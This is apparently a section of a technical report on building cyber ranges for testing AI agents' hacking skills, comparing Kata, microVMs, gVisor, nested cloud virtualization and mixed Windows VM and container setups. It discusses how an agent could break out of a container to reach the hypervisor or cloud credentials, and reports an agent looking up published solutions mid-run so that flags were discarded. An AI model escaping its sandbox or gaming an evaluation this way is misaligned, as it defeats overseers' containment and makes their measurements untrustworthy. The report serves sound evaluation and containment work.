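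The evaluator chooses Kata with one line in a pod's description. *Kata Containers Isolation*, a guide from Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for isolating AI agents, uses the line `runtimeClassName: kata-qemu`. A RuntimeClass is a Kubernetes setting that links such a name to a program for running containers. According to Edgeless Systems' documentation, Kubernetes picks a server for the pod, and containerd, which manages containers on that server, passes the request to the program the RuntimeClass specifies. Without Kata, that program would normally set up namespaces and control groups on the server's own kernel.

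With Kata, containerd instead starts a go-between called a shim. According to Red Hat, whose own product uses Kata with QEMU, the shim creates a virtual machine for the pod and sends the containers to it. The VMM boots the guest kernel, and a program called kata-agent starts inside the guest and creates the containers when the shim tells it to. These are ordinary containers, with namespaces and control groups provided by the guest kernel. According to Kata Containers' architecture document, a single shim now serves the whole pod. The first version of Kata needed seven such processes for a pod with three containers.

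According to Kata Containers' documentation, each pod corresponds to a VM and each container to a process inside it, so containers in the same pod share a kernel. An evaluator imitating a company with separate web and database servers might put both containers in one pod because they belong to the same application. An agent that takes over the web server and exploits a kernel flaw then gets the database as well. The containers also share a network address, so the agent can reach the database without crossing the network or passing a firewall. The range therefore has one host where the evaluator intended two, and its log may record a move between machines that never took place.

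To avoid this, each emulated host needs its own pod. If the real company runs its web server and database on one machine, both should run in a single pod.

Kata users should also check which kernel their pods run. Agent Sandbox suggests running `uname -r` inside the pod and comparing the result with the server's kernel. In its example, the server runs 6.8.0 and the pod prints 6.1.38. The difference proves that the pod has a separate kernel, but that kernel comes from the Kata installation, not the container image, so Debian and Ubuntu containers on the same installation would print the same version by default. To give hosts different kernels, the evaluator has to write a Kata configuration for each kernel file and create a RuntimeClass for each configuration. Otherwise, every Linux host in the range has the same kernel patches, and the Dirty Pipe exploit will again work on all of them or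 none. However, an agent that uses it will now control one guest instead of the whole server.

Most container images, unlike a server's disk, also contain just one application and no `/sbin/init` to start the background services of a normal Linux system. An evaluator who uses Firecracker directly can give it the disk image of a complete Linux system, which boots as a server would. Kata is more convenient, but the resulting system is still much like a container.

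Teams that already have a range on Kubernetes can keep their images and most of their configuration, change one field, and compare the same tasks with and without separate kernels. They may have to fix a few things. For example, Agent Sandbox notes that Kubernetes' direct port forwarding doesn't work with Kata pods.

### Google's microVM pods and gVisor

Cloud providers have started to offer this arrangement ready-made. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* describes a microVM option for Google Kubernetes Engine, its managed Kubernetes service, that combines Kata with Cloud Hypervisor and gives each pod its own VM. The pods' server is itself a rented VM, so this option requires nested virtualization. *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* explains that users request the option by setting the RuntimeClass to `microvm`.

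Google Cloud lists a fixed overhead of a quarter of a processor and 130 MiB of memory per pod, and a start time of one to two seconds. A range with 20 hosts would therefore use five processors and about 2.5 GiB of memory for overhead alone. These figures are far higher than Firecracker's, but they are probably a better guide for planning because they apply to a whole pod in a working cluster.

Some software in a cyber range needs deep control of the kernel, for example to load a kernel module or change firewall rules. Kubernetes can grant this by running a container in privileged mode, but on a shared kernel that gives the container almost full control of the server. In a microVM pod, a privileged container gets administrator rights only in the guest. An evaluator can therefore let an agent gain administrator rights on a host in the range, as it would after a successful attack on a real one.

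MicroVMs make monitoring harder, however. In a range made of ordinary containers, one security sensor on the server can watch every process on every simulated machine, because they all use the same kernel. A sensor outside a microVM can't watch the processes inside it this way, so the evaluator has to install a sensor in each guest, as a company would on its own servers.

Google Cloud also offers gVisor, which people often list with microVMs but which works differently. gVisor is a program that reimplements the interface between Linux and its applications. When a process in the container tries to open a file, gVisor intercepts the request and handles most of it itself, with limited use of the host's kernel. It starts in less than 200 milliseconds and doesn't need nested virtualization.

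In a range, gVisor is a poor stand-in for a Linux host that an agent is supposed to break into. In Google Cloud's example, `uname -r` in a gVisor pod prints `4.19.0-gvisor`, but no Linux 4.19 kernel is running there. The Dirty Pipe flaw is a mistake in how Linux handles pipes, which pass data between programs. gVisor has its own code for pipes, so the exploit doesn't work there. Exploits for other Linux kernel flaws generally fail for the same reason. gVisor also supports only part of the Linux interface and doesn't support privileged containers. It can still be a sensible way to protect a server from the programs that an agent writes.

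### Which of them can run Windows?

Firecracker can't run Windows, because Windows relies on firmware to start and Firecracker has none. Agache and colleagues list its guests as Linux and OSv, a small operating system for running one application in a virtual machine.

Cloud Hypervisor has been able to run Windows guests since version 0.10.0, according to its *Windows Support* document, which reports successful tests with Windows Server 2019 and Windows Server Core 2004. The disk image must support UEFI, the modern type of PC firmware, and include virtio drivers, which Windows doesn't come with. Installing these drivers can take some effort. When Cyberus Technology installed Windows 11 on Cloud Hypervisor, the installer didn't recognize any driver on the newest virtio disc as compatible.

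QEMU, which Proxmox uses, is the usual choice for Windows guests on KVM. Mirantis' *Run Windows guests* lists Windows 10 and 11 as verified on the company's KVM-based cloud software. QEMU's *'microvm' virtual platform (microvm)* describes a much simpler machine type that QEMU can also emulate. It is modeled on Firecracker and lacks both the PCI bus that connects devices in a PC and ACPI, the standard through which firmware describes the hardware to the operating system. Windows depends on ACPI, so it won't start on that machine type. Whether a Windows guest can run on QEMU therefore depends on which machine type is in use.

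The software above the VMM can also rule out Windows. Google's microVM pods use Cloud Hypervisor, but Google Cloud supports them only on Linux servers. Kata boots a Linux kernel in each guest to run kata-agent. So an evaluator can't get a Windows domain controller by changing a pod's RuntimeClass.

A team willing to use Cloud Hypervisor directly could run both Linux and Windows hosts on it, with Linux guests booting straight into a kernel and Windows guests booting through firmware. This would weaken one argument for using full VMs throughout, that anything lighter forces a team to maintain two systems. But the team would have to do without Ludus and the Inspect plugin for Proxmox.

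### MicroVMs and AI agents so far

Cloud companies now market microVMs for AI agents, mainly as a way to contain them. AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*, from June 2026, introduced Lambda MicroVMs, a service for running code that users or AI systems have written. Its suggested uses include coding assistants and vulnerability scanners. Google Cloud recommends its microVM pods for agents that write and run code without supervision. This material supports the claim about containment but not the one about realism, because neither company includes a test of how well an agent attacks a network of microVMs.

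The AWS service would also be a poor fit for a long cyber range. It limits each microVM to eight hours of total running time, about half the length of the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. It also runs only on ARM processors, so an exploit or business program built for the more common x86 servers wouldn't work without changes. Neither limit applies to an evaluator who runs Firecracker on their own x86 server.

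Firecracker's small size reduces the risk from flaws in device emulation, but it relies on KVM just as QEMU does, so a flaw in KVM can threaten containment in both. iximiuz Labs, a training site for server administrators, turned off nested virtualization after a series of serious vulnerabilities in KVM and the Linux kernel. Without nested virtualization, students can't start a microVM inside the site's virtual machines, and the lesson *Run Your Second Firecracker microVM* now carries a notice that the Firecracker course is temporarily unavailable.

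## The case for nested virtualization in rented cloud machines

Evaluators can run full VMs without owning a server by renting an ordinary cloud machine, installing a hypervisor on it, and building the range inside. Proxmox can run there much as it does on physical hardware, so evaluators get Windows hosts, snapshots, and a private network that the cloud provider doesn't manage.

Renting suits evaluators because their demand comes in bursts. A team that bought enough memory to run all 122 attempts from AISI's July exercise at once would leave most of it idle between exercises. With nesting, the team can build one range inside a rented machine, save that machine's disk as an image, start 122 machines from the image, and delete them when the runs end.

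Evaluators can also rent whole physical servers, but these are less flexible. *Janus* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that physical cloud servers take a long time to start, so companies that depend on them keep enough running for peak demand and waste much of that capacity the rest of the time. Virtual machines start on demand, but some operations in the VMs nested inside them become much slower.

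### Levels 0, 1 and 2

Level 0 is the provider's hypervisor, which runs on the physical server. Level 1 is the rented machine, which runs the evaluator's hypervisor. The range's machines are at level 2. If an evaluator runs Proxmox on an Amazon EC2 machine, Amazon's Nitro hypervisor is at level 0, Proxmox is at level 1, and a Windows domain controller in the range is at level 2.

Intel and AMD processors have built-in support for only one layer of virtualization. On Intel processors, the level 0 hypervisor runs in root mode and everything above it runs in guest mode. That includes the level 1 hypervisor, whose code is written for root mode, so level 0 has to emulate the processor's virtualization features for it. *The Turtles Project* (Ben-Yehuda, Day et al., 2010) showed how to do this efficiently on Intel processors. Its version of KVM could run unmodified KVM and VMware at level 1, with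 Linux and Windows guests at level 2.

For each guest, a hypervisor on an Intel processor keeps a control structure, a block of memory that holds the guest's register values, the location of its memory tables, and a list of events that should interrupt it. *NecoFuzz* (2025) explains that nesting requires three of these structures. Level 0 has one for running level 1. Level 1 writes one for its level-2 guest, but the processor can't use it because its memory addresses are valid only inside the rented machine. Level 0 therefore combines the two into a third, which the processor uses to run the level-2 guest. This third structure has to include every event that either hypervisor has listed as interrupting the guest.

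With the combined structure in place, the level-2 guest runs directly on the processor, so most of its instructions take no longer than they would on a physical machine. Delays occur when something interrupts the guest.

### Following one instruction

Programs use the `cpuid` instruction to ask which features the processor has. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor has to answer, because it may want to hide some features from the guest. The switch from a guest to a hypervisor is an exit. In an ordinary VM, `cpuid` causes one exit. Ben-Yehuda and colleagues traced what happens when a level-2 guest runs it:

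1. The guest executes `cpuid`. The processor stops the guest and switches to level 0.
2. Level 0 determines that level 1 should handle this event. It copies the details into the control structure that level 1 wrote and starts level 1's hypervisor.
3. Level 1's hypervisor works out the answer. To do so, it reads seven fields of its control structure and writes four. Each of these 11 accesses causes another exit to level 0.
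4. Level 1's hypervisor executes the instruction that resumes a guest. That instruction works only in root mode, so the processor switches to level 0 again.
5. Level 0 updates the combined control structure and resumes the level-2 guest.

Nesting turned one exit into 13. The instruction took about 100 cycles on the physical machine, 2,600 in an ordinary VM and 58,000 at level 2, where it lasted about 20 microseconds on the test's 2.9 GHz processor. Only about 13,000 of those cycles came from the exits themselves. Level 0 also spent time updating control structures, and the constant switching pushed useful data out of the processor's caches. Level 1's handler missed one of the caches about 400 times, while identical code at level 0 missed it five times.

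Other events can be worse. When a guest wrote to an input/output port, as drivers for older emulated devices do, level 1 caused an average of 31 further exits while handling the write. Events that concern only level 0 add less overhead. For example, if a physical device sends an interrupt, level 0 can handle it and resume the level-2 guest without involving level 1.

Newer Intel processors let level 1 read and write its control structure without an exit, which removes most of the repetition in step 3. Lai and colleagues had this feature on when they timed a million hypercalls, which are direct requests from a guest to its hypervisor. Each took 16,002 cycles, or about 5 microseconds at 3.2 GHz. Every request from level 2 to level 1 must still pass through level 0 in both directions.

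### Merging the memory tables

Memory is the other main source of delay. A program uses virtual addresses, and the kernel keeps a page table that translates them into physical ones, usually in 4 KB pages. On a 64-bit PC, this table is normally a tree four levels deep, so looking up an address takes four memory reads.

In a virtual machine, the guest's physical addresses aren't real either, so the hypervisor keeps a second table to translate them. Each of the four entries the processor needs from the guest's table is at a guest physical address. Finding an entry takes four reads of the hypervisor's table and reading it takes one more, so the four entries take 20 reads. These give the guest physical address of the data, which takes four more reads to translate, for a total of 24. *Hardware Translation Coherence for Virtualized Systems* (2017) notes that these reads must happen one after another.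 *Mitosis* (2019) notes that 24 is the worst case. It applies only when the processor has no recent translation stored.

Nesting adds a third table. If a processor could search all three the same way, the worst case would be 5 × 5 × 5 − 1, or 124 reads. Current processors can follow only two tables, so the hypervisors have to reduce the three to two. KVM usually does this with a method from the Turtles work, in which the level-2 guest keeps its own table and level 0 merges the other two.

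Level 0 begins with an empty merged table and fills it in as the guest uses memory. When the guest touches a new page, the processor finds no translation and exits to level 0. If level 1 hasn't assigned memory to that page yet, level 0 passes the event to level 1, which adds an entry to its own table. Level 0 has made that table read-only to track changes, so adding the entry causes another exit. Level 1 then resumes the guest, which touches the page again and exits again, and level 0 adds the merged entry. Lai and colleagues measured this process at about 56,000 cycles, or 17.5 microseconds.

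Once the entry exists, looking up an address takes at most 24 reads, as in an ordinary VM. In the same study, writing to 8 GB of memory already in the tables took 2.38 seconds in a nested VM and 2.29 seconds in the rented machine around it. The nested figure rose to 6.49 seconds when level 0 was tracking changes to memory, which a provider does while moving a running machine to another server. An evaluator could therefore see a range slow down temporarily with no visible cause.

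Shi, Yu and colleagues, in *A Hardware-Software Co-Design for Efficient Secure Containers*, timed three basic operations at different depths:

| Operation | Container on a physical server | VM on a physical server | VM inside a VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| System call (a program's request to its own kernel) | 0.09 µs | 0.09 µs | 0.09 µs |
| Hypercall | Not applicable | 1.1 µs | 6.7 µs |
| Page fault (first use of a page) | 1.0 µs | 4.3 µs | 34 µs |

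The guest kernel handles system calls without a hypervisor, so they are no slower at level 2. Most of an intruder's commands, such as listing files, reading a configuration or searching for passwords, consist largely of system calls and ordinary computation.

Machines start more slowly under nested virtualization. A Windows VM with 4 GB of memory has about a million 4 KB pages. If it touched them one at a time, at the rates in the table, page faults would take about 36 seconds at level 2 and less than 5 seconds on a physical server. Large pages reduce this considerably, because the same VM has 2,048 pages if each is 2 MB. An evaluator can also start a range well before the agent starts, so that its hosts have already touched most of their memory.

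### How much slower is a whole workload?

Ben-Yehuda and colleagues ran their benchmarks on a server with one active processor core and 3 GB of memory. Compiling the Linux kernel took 324 seconds on the physical machine, 355 in an ordinary VM and 406 at level 2, so it took 14.5% longer at level 2 than in an ordinary VM. On a benchmark of business software written in Java, nesting lowered the score by 7.8%. The paper's abstract gives an overhead of 6–8% for common workloads, which matches the Java result but not the compilation result.

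Network performance depended on the kind of network card. The physical machine sent 940 megabits a second and used 20% of the processor. With virtio cards at both levels, the level-2 guest reached about 75% of the line's capacity and used the whole processor. When the guest controlled a physical network card directly, it reached full speed with 60% of the processor. An emulated older card reached only 25% of capacity in an ordinary VM and less at level 2. If an evaluator doesn't install virtio drivers on a nested Windows host, its network may therefore be very slow.

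More recent studies found a wider range of overhead. *PVM*, by Huang, Lai and colleagues, reports negligible overhead for work that makes little demand on memory, but slowdowns of up to two orders of magnitude for memory-heavy work, especially when many programs use memory at once. Shi and colleagues found that memory-heavy programs took 28% to 226% longer in nested VMs than in ordinary containers on a physical server. That difference includes the overhead of ordinary virtualization as well as nesting.

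These programs constantly claim and release memory, but a file server that is idle until an intruder logs in doesn't, so the worst figures are a poor guide to a typical range.

A software developer's test suite is a closer comparison because it boots several VMs and performs administrative tasks in them. *Revisiting Google Cloud Performance for KVM-based CI* (2026) describes running the tests for Cockpit, a web tool for managing Linux servers. In 2022, tests that took 35 to 45 minutes on a laptop took more than two hours on Google Cloud, with 15 failures, timeouts and crashes. In February 2026, one part of the suite took 5 minutes 18 seconds on a laptop from 2020. It took 6 minutes 31 seconds on one Google machine and 2 minutes 52 seconds on a newer type, with no crashes. This suggests that nesting had become reliable enough for ordinary work, though the newer machine's faster processor probably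 offsets some of the slowdown that nesting causes. The developer estimated that an average of 20 machines would cost about $2,200 a month.

Google Cloud warns customers to expect a slowdown of 10% or more for processor-limited work, and possibly a larger one for work limited by input and output. Password cracking is limited by the processor, and network scanning by input and output. An agent that scans all 65,535 ports on 20 hosts sends about 1.3 million probes. If each probe needed five trips between level 2 and level 1 at 5 microseconds each, nesting would add about half a minute. That hardly matters in a 15-hour run, but it could push a single command past its time limit.

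Researchers have found ways to reduce the overhead of nesting, but most need the provider's cooperation. Ben Zur, Krebs and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Nested Virtualization with HyperTurtle*, moved parts of level 1's work into level 0 and made Kata containers boot up to 27% faster. A customer can't install this on a provider's hypervisor. PVM, a system by Huang and colleagues, needs no changes at level 0 and works even where the provider doesn't offer nesting. Alibaba Cloud uses it for tens of thousands of containers a day. But its guests need a modified Linux kernel, so it could support a cyber range built from Kata pods but not one with Windows machines.

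### Amazon's change in February 2026

For years, EC2 customers could run their own hypervisor only on bare-metal servers. InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Nested Virtualization on EC2 Instances* reports that many developers rented Mac machines to do this because they were the cheapest physical option. The Cockpit developer checked EC2 again for a post dated February 13, 2026, and found it still didn't allow nesting on virtual machines.

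It began to do so that same month, according to AWS's *Nested virtualization on virtual Amazon EC2 instances*. At first, customers could use only three families of machines: C8i, M8i and R8i. The current list, in AWS's *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances*, has 18:

| Type | Families that allow nesting |
|---|---|
| General purpose | M7i, M7i-flex, M8i, M8id, M8i-flex |
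| More processing power | C7i, C7i-flex, C8i, C8id, C8i-flex |
| More memory | R7i, R7iz, R8i, R8id, R8i-flex, X8i |
| More storage | I7i, I7ie |

All of them have Intel processors. The hypervisor at level 1 must be KVM or Microsoft's Hyper-V. Customers turn nesting on with one setting when they launch a machine, or later while it is stopped. AWS doesn't charge extra for nesting, but it advises customers whose work is sensitive to performance or delays to consider bare metal.

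Range builders can therefore run both full VMs and Firecracker on ordinary EC2 machines. InfoQ quotes the head of one hosting company, who welcomed the chance to run microVMs without paying for bare metal.

Under AWS's terms, Amazon protects the boundary between one customer's machine and another's, while the customer is responsible for the level-1 hypervisor and everything inside it. An agent that breaks out of a level-2 guest reaches the evaluator's rented level-1 machine and any cloud account credentials stored there, so evaluators should keep those credentials elsewhere. The agent would need a second escape to reach the provider's server.

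Nesting also exposes more code at level 0 to attack, and according to Shi and colleagues, some providers disable it for that reason. The cloud operator VEXXHOST describes CVE-2026-53359, a 2026 flaw in KVM, as a risk for servers that offer nesting to untrusted guests.

### Google Cloud and Azure

Google and Microsoft have offered nesting since 2017. *Introducing nested virtualization for Google Compute Engine* (Van Woudenberg, 2017) announced a trial version for Linux machines, and Microsoft introduced nesting on its Dv3 and Ev3 families of Azure machines.

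Google Cloud supports only KVM at level 1. Customers can't use nesting on E2 machines, ARM machines, or AMD machines outside the N4D family. They must also bring their own licenses for any licensed system at level 2, including Windows. Teams that prefer Kubernetes can follow Google Cloud's *Use nested VMs with GKE clusters*, which warns that nested VMs may slow down other work on the same server.

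Azure's rules are less clear. Azure runs on Hyper-V, and an answer on Microsoft Q&A, the company's support forum, quotes documentation stating that other hypervisors aren't supported inside Hyper-V machines and are likely to fail. Even so, InfoQ quotes a developer who was running KVM on Azure in 2018, and Ludus, which depends on KVM, lists some Azure machines as suitable hosts. An evaluator can probably get Proxmox working on Azure but shouldn't expect Microsoft to help if it breaks.

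The sources also disagree about whether nesting works with Trusted Launch, a set of protections that Azure now turns on by default for new machines of its current generation. Trusted Launch includes Secure Boot, which lets only signed system software start. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Trusted Launch for Azure virtual machines* listed nesting as unsupported except on the v5 families. By June 2026, Microsoft had removed nesting from the list of unsupported features. But a forum answer online in December 2025, Microsoft Q&A's *Create Azure burstable VM with nested virtualization*, states that nesting and Trusted Launch are incompatible.

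The newer official page deserves more weight, at least for recent machines. For families older than v5, Microsoft Q&A's *Please provide virtualization enabled azure vm list* recommends choosing "Standard" security when creating the machine and warns that changing other options can silently switch the setting back. Azure's cheap, burstable B-series machines don't support nesting with either setting.

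| | Amazon EC2 | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting on virtual machines since | 2026 | 2017 | 2017 |
| Hypervisor at level 1 | KVM or Hyper-V | KVM only | Hyper-V; KVM works without official support |
| Main exclusions | ARM and AMD machines, older Intel families | E2, ARM, most AMD machines | B-series; conflicting advice on Trusted Launch |

### Windows protections and Virtual Secure Mode

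When a customer enables nesting on a Windows machine, AWS EC2 automatically disables Virtual Secure Mode. This matters for Windows ranges because Credential Guard depends on that feature.

Virtual Secure Mode uses a hypervisor to set aside memory that even the Windows kernel can't read. Credential Guard keeps login secrets there. Without Credential Guard, an intruder with administrator rights on a Windows computer can often copy the password hashes of people who have logged in, then use a hash to log in elsewhere without cracking it. Penetration testers call this pass-the-hash.

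AWS's restriction applies to a Windows machine at level 1, so it doesn't directly affect a range whose Windows hosts are at level 2 inside a rented Linux machine. It matters when the rented machine is itself a target. For example, an evaluator might want to imitate a programmer's Windows workstation that has Windows Subsystem for Linux 2, a Microsoft tool that runs Linux in a small VM. A physical workstation can run this tool and Credential Guard together, but on EC2 the tool needs nesting, and turning nesting on disables Credential Guard.

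Whether a Windows guest at level 2 can run Credential Guard depends largely on the hypervisor at level 1. With KVM at level 1, Windows normally has to start Microsoft's hypervisor inside the level-2 guest, so three hypervisors run on top of one another and KVM has to offer virtualization features to its own guests. Ben-Yehuda and colleagues explain that their method can repeat in this way, with each level imitating the processor for the next, but the exits multiply with each level. In their `cpuid` example, the level-1 hypervisor executed 12 instructions that each caused an exit. If a level-2 hypervisor did the same and each of its instructions caused 13 exits, one `cpuid` would cause more than 150. Newer processors would reduce this number, but the extra level would still add substantial overhead.

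Hyper-V can provide Virtual Secure Mode to its guests directly, so a Windows guest on Hyper-V may not need a third hypervisor. Azure, or a Windows machine on EC2 with Hyper-V installed, is therefore more promising for a range that needs Credential Guard, though the evaluator would have to give up Proxmox and Ludus. Google Cloud doesn't support Hyper-V at level 1, so the evaluator would have to use KVM there.

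None of the three providers promises in its guidance on nesting or Trusted Launch that Credential Guard will work in a level-2 guest, so evaluators should test it before they design a range around it. The PowerShell command `Get-CimInstance -Namespace root\Microsoft\Windows\DeviceGuard -ClassName Win32_DeviceGuard` lists the configured and running protections, and a 1 under `SecurityServicesRunning` means that Credential Guard is on. The test should last as long as a real run. AISI turned off such protections in Zero Energy because they worked badly, and a quick check after startup might not reveal that kind of problem.

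Evaluators could instead rent each Windows host as a separate cloud machine, at level 1. Microsoft says customers can enable Credential Guard on Azure machines with Trusted Launch. But by renting separate machines, evaluators would lose the private segment that nesting makes possible.

If Credential Guard stays off, some attacks become easier than they would be on a well-defended network. Recent versions of Windows turn it on by default on many company computers, so an agent that copies a colleague's password hash from memory may get credit for a step that would fail on those computers. However, Credential Guard doesn't protect the account database on a domain controller, where Windows stores the Administrator hash that agents had to recover in Zero Energy. Turning it off could have made it easier for an agent to reach the domain controller, but not to read the hash once it controlled that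 machine.

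## The case for mixing containerized services with Windows virtual machines

A rented machine has a fixed amount of memory, and a range made entirely of full VMs uses it up quickly. In a mixed range, the evaluator uses full VMs only where lighter options won't work, mainly for Windows domain controllers and workstations, and runs the web applications, databases and background hosts as containers.

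Many hosts on a realistic test network are there only for the attacker to find and rule out. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight ranges made of Docker containers, with 156 internal hosts on 39 networks. Only 43 of those hosts are on an attack route. The other 113 are decoys, and running each one as a full VM would waste a lot of memory. But the paper acknowledges that its ranges don't test attacks on Windows domains, and adding a few Windows VMs would fill that gap.

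### Why Windows containers aren't enough

Windows containers normally share the kernel of a Windows host, though in Hyper-V isolation mode each one runs inside a small VM. Active Directory doesn't work in either mode. Microsoft explains that Active Directory keeps a database object for every user and device, even after the device is gone, whereas containers are meant to be short-lived. Windows containers therefore can't join a domain, and nobody can install the Active Directory server role in one, because Microsoft leaves it out of the base image and offers no workaround in its guidance.

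Windows containers can't replace workstations, because they have no graphical desktop and don't support Remote Desktop. They can run web applications and background services, which can log in to a domain through a special type of service account. An evaluator could put a company's internal Windows web application in a container, but the container would still need a Windows machine to run on. Using containers saves memory only if the range has several such applications.

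Samba, an open-source program for Linux, can act as an Active Directory domain controller and runs in a Linux container. It handles logins and directory lookups, so it may be enough for a range where the domain is only background. But Samba is a separate implementation that doesn't share the flaws in Windows code, so an agent's Windows exploits would fail against it for the same reason that Linux kernel exploits fail on gVisor.

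### Game of Active Directory

Builders can get the Windows part of a range ready-made from Game of Active Directory (GOAD), the deliberately vulnerable lab that Palmer and Chen used. It has five Windows VMs, three of them domain controllers. *Game Of Active Directory v2*, its creator's release announcement, describes a parent domain, a child domain and a separate forest. The other two VMs run Microsoft's SQL Server, with a trusted link between them, and one also has a website that accepts uploaded scripts, which gives an intruder a command line.

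Palmer and Chen's attack shows why these hosts need real Windows. They start with an ordinary user's password and exploit PrintNightmare, a flaw in the Windows print service, to take over a server. They also ask a domain controller for a login ticket to the database service. Windows encrypts part of the ticket with a key derived from the service account's password, so an intruder can guess passwords offline until one fits, a technique called Kerberoasting.

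Evaluators have used GOAD to test AI agents. Happe and Cito (2026) ran five model configurations against it in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, and dos Santos (2026) tested NeuroSploit, an open-source attack program, in *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*. Happe and Cito's five VMs used 20 GB of memory and 103 GB of disk space, and installation took two to three hours.

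GOAD's developers can't distribute finished disk images, because the lab uses Windows evaluation licenses that expire after 180 days. Each team has to build its own copy, and the build can break when outside downloads change. Happe and Cito had to remove one step because Microsoft no longer offered a database tool that the installer expected. Linux container images are easier to preserve, because a team can publish the exact files it tested and another team can run them years later.

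OWASP's *Game of Active Directory* lists smaller versions with two or three VMs, which teams with less memory can use. Other setups add Linux hosts. Orange Cyberdefense's *wazuh* describes an official extension that adds a monitoring server and installs monitoring software on every Windows machine. In a variant called Dracarys, according to Ludus, the attacker starts at a Linux host and must work toward control of a Windows domain. These additions are also full VMs, but containers could fill some of the same roles.

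GOAD is popular and its solutions are public, so a model may have seen them in training. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports that an agent looked up published solutions during a run on Dante, a commercial lab, and the researchers had to discard five of its 19 flags. Blocking internet access prevents lookups but doesn't remove what a model has already learned. Evaluators should at least change GOAD's names and passwords, and preferably some of its attack routes.

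### Containers inside a Linux virtual machine

The simplest way to add containers to a Windows range is to create a Linux VM on the range's network, install Docker in it, and run the services there. By default, Docker gives the containers private addresses inside the VM and forwards selected VM ports to them, so other machines reach the services only through the VM's address. For example, a wiki might use port 80 and a code server port 3000.

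The evaluator can use Docker's macvlan driver to make each container look like a separate machine. Docker's *Macvlan network driver* explains that the driver gives each container its own hardware address, as if the container had a network card plugged into the physical network. The evaluator then assigns each container an IP address from the range's own segment. Docker warns that most cloud providers block macvlan traffic, but in a nested range the traffic stays on the evaluator's virtual switch inside the rented machine, so the provider never handles it. The evaluator only has to make sure this switch accepts several hardware addresses from one VM.

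Containers also need the right name server. Windows computers find their domain controller through DNS, the system that translates names into addresses, and the domain controller usually runs the DNS server. Happe and Cito therefore pointed their Kali machine at the main domain controller. An evaluator has to do the same for each container that uses the domain, and add the containers' names to the domain's DNS by hand, because containers don't normally register themselves. Small DNS mistakes can stop a whole range from working. Ludus' *Game of Active Directory (GOAD)* describes fixing failed domain synchronization by removing one extra DNS server from the affected Windows machine.

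### Virtual machines and LXC containers on one Proxmox bridge

Proxmox can run containers next to full VMs without Docker. It uses LXC, whose containers each hold a full Linux installation, including `/sbin/init` and the usual background services. The evaluator creates a container from a template, connects it to the same bridge as the Windows VMs, and gives it an IP address. Proxmox makes the connection with a pair of linked virtual network cards, one in the container and one on the bridge, so each container has its own MAC and IP addresses from the start.

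Proxmox also has one startup list for containers and virtual machines. The evaluator gives each machine a position and a delay, so the domain controller can start first and the others two minutes later.

The main disadvantage is that LXC containers share the Proxmox server's kernel. An agent that uses a kernel flaw to break out of a container gains control of the hypervisor and, through it, every VM in the range. If Proxmox runs on a physical server, the agent then controls a real machine. Even if Proxmox runs inside a rented VM, the agent can read every virtual disk, including the domain controller's, and collect the final objective without attacking the domain. With Docker inside a VM, the same breakout gives the agent only that VM and its containers.

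### Virtual machines inside Kubernetes

Teams that already run their Linux services on Kubernetes can run the Windows machines there too. KubeVirt, an open-source extension, adds a Kubernetes object type for virtual machines. When the evaluator submits such an object, KubeVirt creates a pod and starts QEMU inside it, and QEMU boots Windows from a disk in the cluster's storage. The evaluator can then use the same commands to list, start and delete both VMs and containers.

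A common KubeVirt network setup can prevent Windows workstations from reaching their domain controller. In this setup, the guest has a private address, usually 10.0.2.2, and KubeVirt translates between it and the pod's address. This works for a web server, but a domain controller registers the address of its own network card in the domain's DNS. A workstation that looks up the domain controller would get 10.0.2.2, which is also the workstation's own address if it uses the same setup. The evaluator can avoid this by connecting the Windows VMs to a separate network with fixed addresses, using an add-on such as Multus.

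An evaluator can also run QEMU in a container without KubeVirt. Agent Sandbox's *Windows Sandbox Example* does this with an open-source image that downloads Windows, installs it and runs it under QEMU. The first start takes 10 to 30 minutes. Later starts are quick because Windows stays on a persistent disk, though deleting the sandbox deletes the disk. The pod needs at least two processors and 4 GiB of memory. This saves no memory compared with an ordinary Windows VM, but it lets Kubernetes manage the VM.

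Agent Sandbox's example lists three network ports, all for viewing or controlling the Windows desktop. A domain controller needs many more, including those for DNS, Kerberos logins, directory lookups and file sharing. The evaluator would have to check that all of them work from the other hosts, or give Windows its own address. *QEMU*, a more general container for running virtual machines, supports macvlan for assigning that address. The Windows example also runs as a privileged container with access to the server's virtualization device, so an agent that escapes from QEMU into the container is close to controlling the server.

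| Method | What controls startup order | How the evaluator manages it | What an agent reaches by breaking out of a Linux container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker in a Linux VM | A script that waits for the domain controller before starting Docker's services | Separate tools for VMs and containers | One Linux VM and its other containers |
| LXC on Proxmox | Proxmox's startup list | One interface | The Proxmox server |
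| KubeVirt | Checks written into each pod | Kubernetes | The Kubernetes server |
| QEMU in a container | Checks written into each pod | Kubernetes, plus the image's own settings | The Kubernetes server |

The last two can run their Linux pods with Kata, so a breakout from a container leads only to a small VM. For a team that already has a Proxmox range, Docker in a Linux VM is probably the best choice. It keeps the agent away from the hypervisor's kernel, and AISI's Inspect plugin and Ludus can treat the container host like any other VM.

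### Earlier mixed ranges

Security researchers built mixed ranges before anyone needed them to test AI. DETERLab, a US testbed that opened in 2004, at first lent researchers physical machines. Ukwandu and colleagues list it among testbeds that emulate networks, as they do Emulab, the older testbed it was based on. DETERLab's developers later let researchers run each host as a physical machine, a QEMU virtual machine, a Linux container or a single process. A researcher studying a computer worm could run a few victims in full detail and thousands of others as processes. DETERLab's successor, SPHERE, adds embedded devices and industrial controllers.

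minimega, from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, offers a similar choice in one program. The command `vm launch kvm` starts a full VM and `vm launch container` starts a container, and the same setting connects either one to a virtual network. An experimenter can therefore switch a host's substrate without redesigning the network around it, which would be useful for measuring whether the substrate changes an agent's score.

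The Czech platform KYPO runs on OpenStack, software for operating a private cloud, and puts Docker inside VMs. KYPO CRP announced support for Windows machines in a later release. According to KYPO CRP, active development has ended, but its successor, CyberRangeCZ, remains compatible.

KYPO CRP's *Docker Containers in Sandbox Definitions* describes how to run containers inside a range's VMs. The range's author writes a file that names each container, the VM that runs it, and a port on that VM. In the example, a Debian VM runs two containers, one on port 2222 and the other on port 2223, and students log in to either with SSH.

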